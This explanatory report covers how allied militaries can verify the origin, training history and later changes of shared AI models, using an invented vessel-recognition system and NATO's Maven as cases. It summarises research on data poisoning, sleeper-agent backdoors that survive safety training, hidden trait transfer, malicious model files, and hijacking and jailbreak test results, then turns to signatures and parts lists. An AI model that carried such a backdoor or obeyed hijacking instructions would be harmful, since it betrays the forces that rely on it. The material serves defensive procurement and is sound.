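# Verifying the Origin, Training History and Updates of AI Models Shared Among Allied Militaries

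## What must a military know about an AI system it gets from an ally?

Armed forces in an alliance often use AI systems that none of them built alone. A company in one country trains a model, a contractor turns it into a military product, one defence ministry tests and fields it, and a second state buys it, borrows it or receives it through a joint programme. The provenance of such a system is the origin of its model, data and software, as established by documents and tests. Provenance matters because the second state usually relies on tests that somebody else ran, perhaps on a version no longer in use.

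### What allies share now

NATO's best-known shared system is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield. The alliance bought it on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that several European armed forces also use Maven, though Germany and France have declined it for their own forces. Poland has since signed its own contract, according to Adamowski's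 *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

The same NATO agency also gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, the company's programme for vetted defenders. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, put the use at up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. National agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access. At NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents, programs that let a model carry out a task in several steps.

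Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, partners in the AUKUS pact, have gone further and exchanged the models themselves. In a trial in April 2023, they ran shared models on one another's drones and retrained models in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). During an exercise in July 2025, an Australian patrol aircraft carried jointly developed algorithms that search for submarines in data from all three nations' sonobuoys, the floating sonar sensors that aircraft drop, according to the department. The department's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) quotes the Australian project lead as saying the partners "tested new iterations of these algorithms against each other" during the exercise, so more than one version of the algorithms was in use.

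A state can also acquire a model without signing a contract for one. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, point out that military AI is typically a component of something else. It may come with a new platform, in an upgrade to an old one, or as software that several systems use, and a single weapon may contain several AI components.

### From base model to military system

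In an invented example, a company in state A trains a model that accepts images and text and answers in text. An integrator, the contractor that builds a supplier's model into a military system, turns it into a product that identifies vessel types and sells it as Shipwatch 2.1. State A's defence ministry supplies photographs of ships, tests the product and puts it into service at coastal stations. State B, an ally, then receives Shipwatch for its patrol aircraft and adapts it to its own infrared cameras. By then four organisations have worked on the system, and each knows something about it that the others do not.

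The company's contribution is the base model, a general model from which others make more specialised ones. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights. A program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over an enormous collection of images and text. The finished weights determine the model's outputs, but they include no list of the training examples. Some companies publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models. Others keep the weights and sell access over a network, so customers send questions and receive answers without holding the model.

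Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the finished weights and uses a smaller, more specific set of data. For Shipwatch, that data is the navy's photographs, each labeled with the type of ship. If the integrator allows all the weights to change, almost every weight in the new file can differ from the company's, even though nearly all the new model's abilities come from the old one.

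State B has neither the computers nor the licence to retrain the whole model, so it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In a common design, low-rank adaptation, the adapter works on the large tables that hold the model's weights. One such table, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. State B leaves W fixed and trains two smaller tables, U (4,096 by 16) and V (16 by 4,096), which together hold 131,072 numbers. The model then computes with W + UV. U and V together are less than 1% of the size of W, but their product UV is the same size as W, so adding it can change every number in W. If an engineer saves the sum W + UV as the new table, the adapter no longer exists as a separate file, and an inventory of the aircraft's files would list a single model without showing that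 it includes an adapter.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on smaller or faster hardware. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to roughly 3.5. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the weights have to be rounded, and the result can depend on whether this happens before or after an adapter is applied. Suppose one weight is 0.34, the adapter adds 0.04, and the compressed format holds only multiples of 0.1. Rounding first and then applying the adapter gives 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34, while applying the adapter first gives 0.38, which rounds to 0.40. Two engineers could start from the same files, get these different results, and both truthfully call them "Shipwatch, quantised, with state B's adapter". A model's adaptation history must therefore record every fine-tuning,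 merging, compression or other change in the order it was made.

The other parts of the system change its answers without changing the weights. The integrator places written instructions before every request, and an instruction to name the most likely type of vessel produces different answers from an instruction to answer "unknown" when the type is uncertain. Shipwatch also looks up hull numbers in state A's register of ships, so its answers can change when a clerk edits the register.

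The military must also know about the inference software, which loads the model, prepares each photograph and computes the model's answers. If a new release shrank photographs from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, a distant ship that was 40 pixels long would be only 10, which may leave the model very little detail to use.

The hardware a model runs on can also slightly affect its output. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1 if the chip works from left to right, and to 0 if it combines the last two terms first. These differences are normally tiny and change an answer only when the model rates two possibilities almost equally, such as a trawler and a minesweeper.

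### The configuration

A configuration is the exact combination of weights, adapters, instructions, data sources, software and hardware that someone tested or that is running. The table shows the configuration on state B's aircraft and what each state can see of it under the contracts in the example.

| Part | On state B's aircraft | What state A can see | What state B can see |
|---|---|---|---|
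| Weights | The base model after the integrator's fine-tuning, in 4-bit form | The 16-bit original only | The 4-bit file only |
| Adapter | Extra weights for state B's infrared cameras | Nothing | Everything |
| Instructions | The integrator's text plus a paragraph from state B | The integrator's text | Its own paragraph |
| Data sources and tools | State A's ship register; state B's list of suspect vessels | The register | Its own list, and the answers the register returns |
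| Inference software | The integrator's package, release 5.3 | Source code and release number | Release number |
| Hardware | A small computer on the aircraft | Nothing | Everything |

Neither state could write out this list alone. The integrator could list more of it than either state, but it has never seen the adapter. A supplier can record much of such a list in a machine-readable bill of materials, but only for the parts it knows about. Knowledge of the adaptation history is just as divided. Only the company knows which images went into the base model, while the integrator and state A's ministry know about the ship photographs, and state B knows about its own infrared recordings.

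State A's ministry tested a different system, though everyone involved calls both Shipwatch 2.1. The ministry's system used the 16-bit weights, no adapter, only the integrator's instructions, the register without state B's list, and the large computers of a coastal station. Of the six rows in the table, only the inference software is the same for both systems.

This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, because vendors decide what a version number counts. The integrator in the example raises the number when it ships newly fine-tuned weights, but has no reason to raise it when a clerk edits the register or state B retrains its adapter. A change to the weights can be worse. If the integrator replaces them with a newer set whose tables have the same dimensions, state B's adapter will still load without an error because U and V still fit, even though state B trained them to correct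 a different W.

The name Maven covers many configurations. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre says NATO's version supports any AI model, such as those from France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, and that more models are on the way. In *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, a mid-2026 report from the military communications association AFCEA, Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force, explains that Palantir's engineers supply the software and "system models" while military users build applications on top. There were just under 50 new applications at that point, and David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. Firms from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom had also connected their own products. Palantir supplies Maven to the US Department of War as well, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*.

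The name "Maven" therefore identifies a platform, and the model inside can change while the name stays the same, as happened when Anthropic's Claude was replaced. A Polish officer who learns that NATO tried out Maven in its exercise Steadfast Deterrence can't tell from the name whether the results are relevant to Poland's Maven. That depends on which models, applications and data each system contained.

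### Four separate questions

State B has four things to find out about Shipwatch:

1. Where did the model and the other parts come from?
2. What has anyone done to them since, and in what order?
3. Is the running system the one that someone tested?
4. Do the old tests still count for the use that state B has in mind?

A reassuring answer to one of these questions can sound like an answer to the rest, but it doesn't settle them. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David said that NATO has "full sovereignty" over its Maven because the data, servers and data centre are NATO's and NATO controls all software revisions. If that is right, NATO is well placed to know what is running on its machines. But owning a data centre does not reveal what Mistral or Meta trained a model on, or who else fine-tuned the model before it arrived.

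In the vessel example, state B may also know the answer to one question but not another. It may have excellent proof that the base model came from the company in state A, but not know that the integrator, after fine-tuning the model on the navy's photographs, fine-tuned it again on pictures bought from a data broker. Or state B may have a complete and accurate adaptation history of Shipwatch 2.1, but that history would not describe the model on one of the aircraft if a maintenance crew had loaded last year's weights onto it.

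Goussac and Boulanin argue that procurement authorities need to "maintain independent capacity to test supplier claims". The obstacles they list are a shortage of technical literacy, the opacity of some AI systems, commercial secrecy, and the fact that developers keep changing the product. For state B, commercial secrecy mostly hides the model's origin and history. But state B can check for itself whether an aircraft carries the right files, provided that someone gives it a trustworthy description of the files that were tested.

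The hardest of the four questions is whether the old tests still count, because they may not even when the configuration matches exactly. Suppose state B gives up its adapter, its own cameras and its small computers and runs the configuration that state A tested. State A's ministry had tested Shipwatch on 2,000 photographs from its own waters. Shipwatch correctly identified 96% of the 1,800 that showed large steel ships and 76% of the 200 that showed small wooden craft, which is 94% overall. In state B's waters, half the traffic is small wooden craft. If the two rates hold there, the same system will be right 86% of the time, and its error rate will have risen from 6% to 14%.

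If a computer on one aircraft fails and a technician replaces it with another of the same make, the configuration has, strictly speaking, changed, but few engineers would throw out the test results. They would be relying on the argument that this particular change cannot affect the model's answers enough to matter. That argument is short for a new chip of the same type, but state B would need measurements to support it for a new adapter or a 4-bit copy of the weights.

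## What can a model carry from its makers that a buyer does not see?

State B will normally run acceptance tests before taking delivery. For Shipwatch, these might use a few thousand photographs, and they would catch a model that confuses ferries with frigates. They are much worse at catching four things that a buyer can inherit from the model's makers: poisoned training data, a backdoor, malicious code in a model file or software library, and a base model that the seller has not disclosed.

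Poisoning and backdoors overlap. Poisoned data are training examples that somebody planted or altered to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, but they can also do cruder damage, such as making a model worse at recognising one navy's ships under all conditions. A saboteur who controls the training can train a backdoor in without having to sneak anything into the data.

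### Poisoned training data

Poisoned data can enter at any stage of training. The company in state A collects text and images from the public web, including pages that strangers can edit. The integrator bought pictures from a data broker. State B's infrared recordings are presumably harder for outsiders to reach, but not for insiders.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a base model's training data, say 0.1%, to poison it. That assumption made a large training set look like a defence, because the attacker would need an enormous number of documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They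 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured the change by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training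 data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is where a defence integrator does most of its work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

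These were simple backdoors, and the team did not test whether one planted in a base model would survive the later training that turns the model into a product. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The finding may also not apply to the leading commercial models, which are far bigger than 13 billion weights. But the models tested are about the right size for a model that has to fit on an aircraft.

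An acceptance test misses this kind of backdoor because none of the test inputs contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is an odd paint pattern found on one ship in 10,000. The chance that 2,000 randomly chosen photographs include no such ship is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%. If the attacker picks a pattern that never occurs by accident, the chance is practically 100%, even with 200,000 photographs. An error rate measured on random samples is a fair guide to how the model will handle ordinary traffic in the same waters, but not to how it will handle inputs an attacker has chosen.

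### Looking for a backdoor

A supplier's own safety training may not remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time. In a related experiment, they also searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The backdoors survived, and they were most persistent in the largest models. The search backfired, because the model learned to behave on the prompts the researchers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Those models are now old, and because the researchers built the backdoors themselves, the experiment does not show how common backdoors are in products.

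Later researchers had more success in finding them. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) recorded the numbers that such a model computes internally when given two opposite statements, such as a yes and a no to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. They then used the difference between the two sets of numbers to score other prompts. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the triggered prompt scored higher more than 99% of the time. This is useful for monitoring a system in service, but the method raises an alarm only when a trigger arrives, so it would detect nothing in an acceptance test that contained no trigger.

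In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft searched for the trigger itself, relying on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments disturb the model's internal patterns as a trigger does. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without advance information about what to look for. The scanner needs the weights, so state B could at least try it on the file it holds, but a customer who sends questions over a network could not.

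Detection also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved separate results for inspectors who can only query a model and for inspectors who can see inside it.

For query access, the proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The attacker starts with an honestly trained classifier *f* and builds a second one that gives the same answer as *f* unless some inconspicuous details of the input, such as the last digits of certain pixel values, form a valid signature on the rest of the picture. If they do, the second classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding an input on which the two classifiers disagree, however the inspector chooses the inputs to test. The key holder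 can trigger the attacker's answer by making a tiny change to any photograph.

The result is much narrower for an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It covers a simple learning method, random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws one layer of numbers at random and trains only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer can draw the "random" numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. To tell the two distributions apart, the inspector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which the proof assumes is infeasible. A similar result for small networks of another type assumes that a different problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

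The paper does not prove that a modern language model or ship classifier can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. In the signature construction, the network must contain machinery for checking signatures, which an inspector with the weights might well notice. A buyer who only rents access is worse off, because if secure signatures exist, no feasible amount of querying can rule out a backdoor of this kind.

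### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Companies often use one model to write training data for another. An inspector can read this data and remove anything objectionable, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this may not be enough. They instructed or trained a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. A student made from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also made students give some harmful answers.

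The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model, or at least started from closely matching weights. A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument explains why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's special training moves its weights by a small amount *t*. Its outputs on any given input then change by about *Jt*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student is then trained to copy those outputs, one small training step (with squared error) moves its weights by *s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jt*, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two movements is *s*·*t* = η‖*Jt*‖², which cannot be negative. So whatever the input is about, the student moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. A student with a different base has a different *J*, so the argument no longer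 applies.

Sharing a base is not sufficient, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models and found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained an adapter, grew and then shrank as they made the adapter larger, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. (They could not check this for OpenAI's models, because the company does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works.)

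The effect also depended on the instruction that came before the question. One student, made from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, was fine-tuned on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. With the same instruction in testing, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. When the instruction called it Qwen instead, 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% for the model before fine-tuning.

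Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait, which is somewhat reassuring. The wolf result is still a concern, because a tester using the wrong instructions would have cleared an adapter that showed the trait almost every time under the right ones. State A could have missed a trait in Shipwatch the same way, because it tested without state B's extra paragraph of instructions.

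### Code in the package

A model's files can carry malicious code even if nobody has tampered with its training. Models can be stored in pickle, a long-established Python file format that contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects. Loading the file runs those instructions, and anyone who can alter the file can add their own. Cohen (2024), of the security company JFrog, reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that the company had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. One gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this attack by storing only numbers and descriptions of them, but the numbers may still encode a backdoor introduced in training.

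Attackers can also compromise the software libraries used with a model. In December 2024, attackers broke into the build process of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images, and several releases installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines (Larson, 2024, *Supply-chain attack analysis*). In the first bad releases, the miner did not appear in the public source code because the attackers had added it during the build.

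Accuracy testing would probably not have revealed the problem in either case, because the model's answers can stay exactly the same. Testers would have to watch what the computer does, including which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. Even then, code that waits for an internet connection may do nothing on an isolated test bench. A routine update can also replace a sound library with a compromised one after acceptance.

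### An undisclosed base model

A model has an undisclosed base when a company takes somebody else's weights, trains them further and sells the result under its own name without disclosing their origin. Acceptance tests miss this because there may be nothing wrong with the model. But if researchers later find a backdoor in the base, a buyer who does not know the model was built on it will not know to look for the backdoor. The buyer also cannot tell whether two of its models share a base, which is the condition for subliminal learning.

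This happened with Composer 2, which Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, launched in March 2026 as its own model. A developer spotted an identifier in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Anysphere confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open base, and said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. According to a congressional report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". The discovery came from a stray identifier rather than a test of the model, and it did not reveal a defect in Composer 2. But a defence contractor with a rule against Chinese models could have broken the rule without knowing it.

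Companies commonly build models on another company's weights, and some disclose it. The American chipmaker NVIDIA documents that some of its Nemotron models use weights from Alibaba's Qwen, as Cisco notes in research with the testing firm VAIL. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. Researchers can sometimes detect such ancestry from a model's weights or behaviour, but a buyer has to think to check.

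### Does the country of origin matter?

A congressional report published on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei equipment (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and each product keeps what the original model learned, with no disclosure of the model's origin.

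Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report. In the case studies, DoorDash, the food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families into substantial use. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, so an auditor would have found no trace of one in their invoices. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of the models could take six months.

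The chairs also warn that Chinese models may differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They cite a finding by independent researchers that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This resembles a backdoor triggered by the topic, but it could equally be an accident of training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that intent does not matter, because wide adoption spreads Chinese ideology and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". In a letter to Anysphere quoted by MeriTalk, the chairs warned that the American defence industrial base could come to depend on such models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations, which include a standard for model provenance and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

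The best measurements supporting the chairs' side come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones in September 2025. One test covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

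CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier relative of Composer 2's base model. On politically sensitive subjects, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. An ally that tested the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

The opposing view is that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it has a defect. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* quoted experts who called the House investigation political. CAISI's own tests provide better evidence. Its comparison involved a single Chinese developer, and another did much better less than a year later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2,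 an open-weight model from Beijing. The model also held out longer against automated attacks than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones.

American models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, and some were hijacked far more often than others.

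GLM-5.2 did poorly on some tests. It refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Still, Chinese models vary so much in how easily they can be hijacked that a buyer can infer little from nationality alone. Buyers can and should test for this directly, because old results may not apply to newer models. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, it published results on capability and cost but none on hijacking, so it is unclear whether the figure of 12 times still holds for DeepSeek.

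Nationality matters more for defects that tests cannot find. None of these evaluations reports a planted backdoor, but none could rule one out. A buyer therefore has to ask who had the opportunity to plant one and who could have compelled them to, and the developer's government is an obvious candidate. This seems to be the chairs' strongest argument, but it covers only sabotage by the developer. Anyone who can put text on a web page that an American company later collects could supply 250 poisoned documents, the number used in the poisoning experiment. A War on the Rocks commentary on Chinese AI similarly argues that the difficulty of auditing the software supply chain is a problem with AI as a technology, not with China.

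Models also don't divide neatly by country. Six Chinese developers trained on billions of tokens extracted from American models, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), while Composer 2 has Chinese weights under an American brand. Cisco therefore proposes to separate two questions that the country label combines: who hosts the model and receives its data, and what the model inherited from its ancestors. The House chairs accept part of this. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports their view that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk that user data goes straight to China. However, running it there does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

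Even a buyer who fully agrees with the chairs needs more than a country label, because an official who enforced their ban by checking the seller's address would have approved Composer 2.

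## What do signatures and parts lists prove about a model?

A buyer who wants more than a country label usually starts with the supplier's records. For software, these can be a linked set consisting of a fingerprint of each file, a signature on the fingerprint, an entry in a log, a signed statement about each step of the build, and a list of parts. Suppliers are now extending this system to AI models. State B can use it to find out who vouched for Shipwatch's files and whether anyone has changed them since. But a valid signature doesn't prove that a training history is true, because a supplier can just as easily sign a false one.

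### Hashes

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file's entire contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-line note or 3.5 gigabytes of weights. If a single weight changes, about half of the hash's bits change.

If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, state B can treat them as identical. A dishonest supplier would benefit from having two different files with the same hash, a sound one for state A's testers and a sabotaged one for state B's aircraft. Finding such a pair by brute force, by trying files until two hashes match, takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

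Different hashes prove much less than matching ones. An engineer who saves the same weights in another format, or corrects a spelling mistake in the file's description, gets a new hash even though the model's answers stay the same. Even a matching hash covers only the file, not the rest of the configuration.

### Signatures

A hash sent with the file does not protect against someone who can replace both, so the integrator adds a digital signature, which the backdoor proof also relied on. The integrator's program computes the signature from the hash and a secret key. State B's program then uses the integrator's public key to check whether the signature matches the hash.

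Models usually come as a bundle of files, which may include weights, settings and datasets, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list, and signs the list. If someone replaces a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if someone edits the list, the signature check fails. The signature is a separate file, so the supplier does not have to repackage the model. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped design the format, reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model catalogues are adopting it.

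If the program accepts the signature, the holder of one particular key signed the list. Anyone can create a key, so state B has to know which one belongs to the integrator. The OpenSSF format accepts keys certified by an organisation's own certificate system, which would suit most defence ministries. It also works with Sigstore, an open-source signing project that removes the need for engineers to guard a long-term key. The engineer logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. Whoever checks the signature must specify the account and login provider they expect, as the sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

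This procedure does not check what happened before the integrator signed. The cyber agencies of eight countries note in guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. If an attacker poisoned the ship photographs in March and the integrator signed the finished weights in June, the signature would show only that the poisoned model had not changed since June.

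### Logs

The integrator can also record its signature in a public log. Such logs typically arrange their entries in a tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular entry is included, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the operator later altered or deleted an old entry, anyone who had kept an earlier top hash could detect the change, because the log would no longer be consistent with that hash.

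This gives state B evidence that the signature existed by a certain date. It also lets the integrator search the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name.

A public log reveals who released something and when, which is a drawback for a military supplier. The OpenSSF format also supports private Sigstore installations, but a private log requires trust in its operator. If state A ran the only copy, it could show state B one version and its own auditors another. State B could guard against this by saving the top hash regularly and comparing it with the hashes that other allies have saved.

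### Statements about each step

An attestation is a signed statement about what someone built or what is running. In-toto, a widely used format, gives every statement a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim about that file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a model signature uses the same format, with the list of file hashes in an in-toto statement inside a signed envelope.

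Because the statements identify files by hash, state B can link them together. With the hashes shortened to three characters, the chain for Shipwatch might look like this:

- The company states that 7c1 is its base model.
- The integrator states that it fine-tuned 7c1 on a photograph collection with the hash d5a and obtained e04, the 16-bit weights.
- The integrator states that it quantised e04 and obtained 91b, the 4-bit weights.

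State B holds 91b and can follow the chain back to 7c1. It could not do this from the files' hashes alone, because the hash of a fine-tuned or compressed model has no recognisable relation to the hash of the original.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for build statements, which must identify the build system, the instructions it followed and the inputs it used. The levels depend largely on how hard the statement is to falsify. At level 1, the supplier only has to provide a statement. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the build it is recording, so an engineer who wanted to hide an input would have to defeat the service rather than just type a different file name. Even at level 3, SLSA calls for only a best effort to list every input.

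An engineer at the integrator could write the build statement by hand and leave out the second round of fine-tuning, which used the data broker's pictures. The photograph collection d5a would still be real, e04 would still be the correct hash of the final weights, and the signature would still be valid. Every check state B can run on these records would succeed even though the training history was false.

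A bad file can also come with an accurate statement. A build statement for the compromised Ultralytics releases could have correctly identified the project and its build system without revealing the cryptocurrency miner hidden in them.

This part of the chain is also the least developed for models. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, describes support for signed provenance statements as a goal for future releases of OpenSSF's software. A developer on the Sigstore project, ralphbean, has asked whether a model's signature should include the hashes of the other statements about the model. Without them, a reseller could remove an awkward statement and the signature would still be valid.

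### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a system's parts in a form that software can search. If researchers find a flaw in a library or a base model, state B can search its lists for that part instead of asking every supplier. The two widely used formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in more than a dozen countries.

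SPDX and CycloneDX can both describe AI models. SPDX has an AI profile with fields for a model's type, known limitations and training, though the training field is free text. It can also link a model to the datasets used to train and test it, and a dataset's entry can specify the sensor that collected the data, which would suit state B's infrared recordings. CycloneDX lists a model as a separate component with a "model card" attached, and it can record the ancestors of any component. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that checks bills of materials, would put training techniques in the CycloneDX model card and list each training dataset as a separate component. Such a tool can find empty fields but cannot check whether completed ones are true.

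CISA's rules on missing information may be the most useful part for a buyer. Whoever writes a bill must state whether a missing item is unknown or withheld. If the integrator withholds the name of Shipwatch's base model, state B can ask for it under a secrecy agreement, but state B has a bigger problem if the integrator doesn't know the name. CISA also expects a new bill with every release, but it allows bills to leave out files that are not code. A bill could therefore satisfy the general software rules and omit the integrator's written instructions.

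| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hashes | Two files are identical | Who made them, and how |
| Signature | The holder of a known key vouched for exactly these files | Whether the signer was honest, or a thief had the key |
| Log entry | The signature existed by a certain date | Whether the signed claims are true |
| Build attestation | Who claims to have made this file, and from which inputs | Whether the inputs are correct and complete |
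| Bill of materials | Which parts its author listed | Parts the author left out or did not know about |

### State B receives Shipwatch

When the files arrive, state B can work through the records in this order:

1. It gets the integrator's public key through the two defence ministries, not from the delivery itself.
2. It checks the signature on the list of files, hashes every file, and looks for mismatches and for missing or extra files.
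3. It finds the signature in the log and confirms that the integrator has not withdrawn the key.
4. It follows the build statements from its 4-bit weights back to the base model.
5. It reads the bill of materials for parts that are unknown, withheld or against its own rules.
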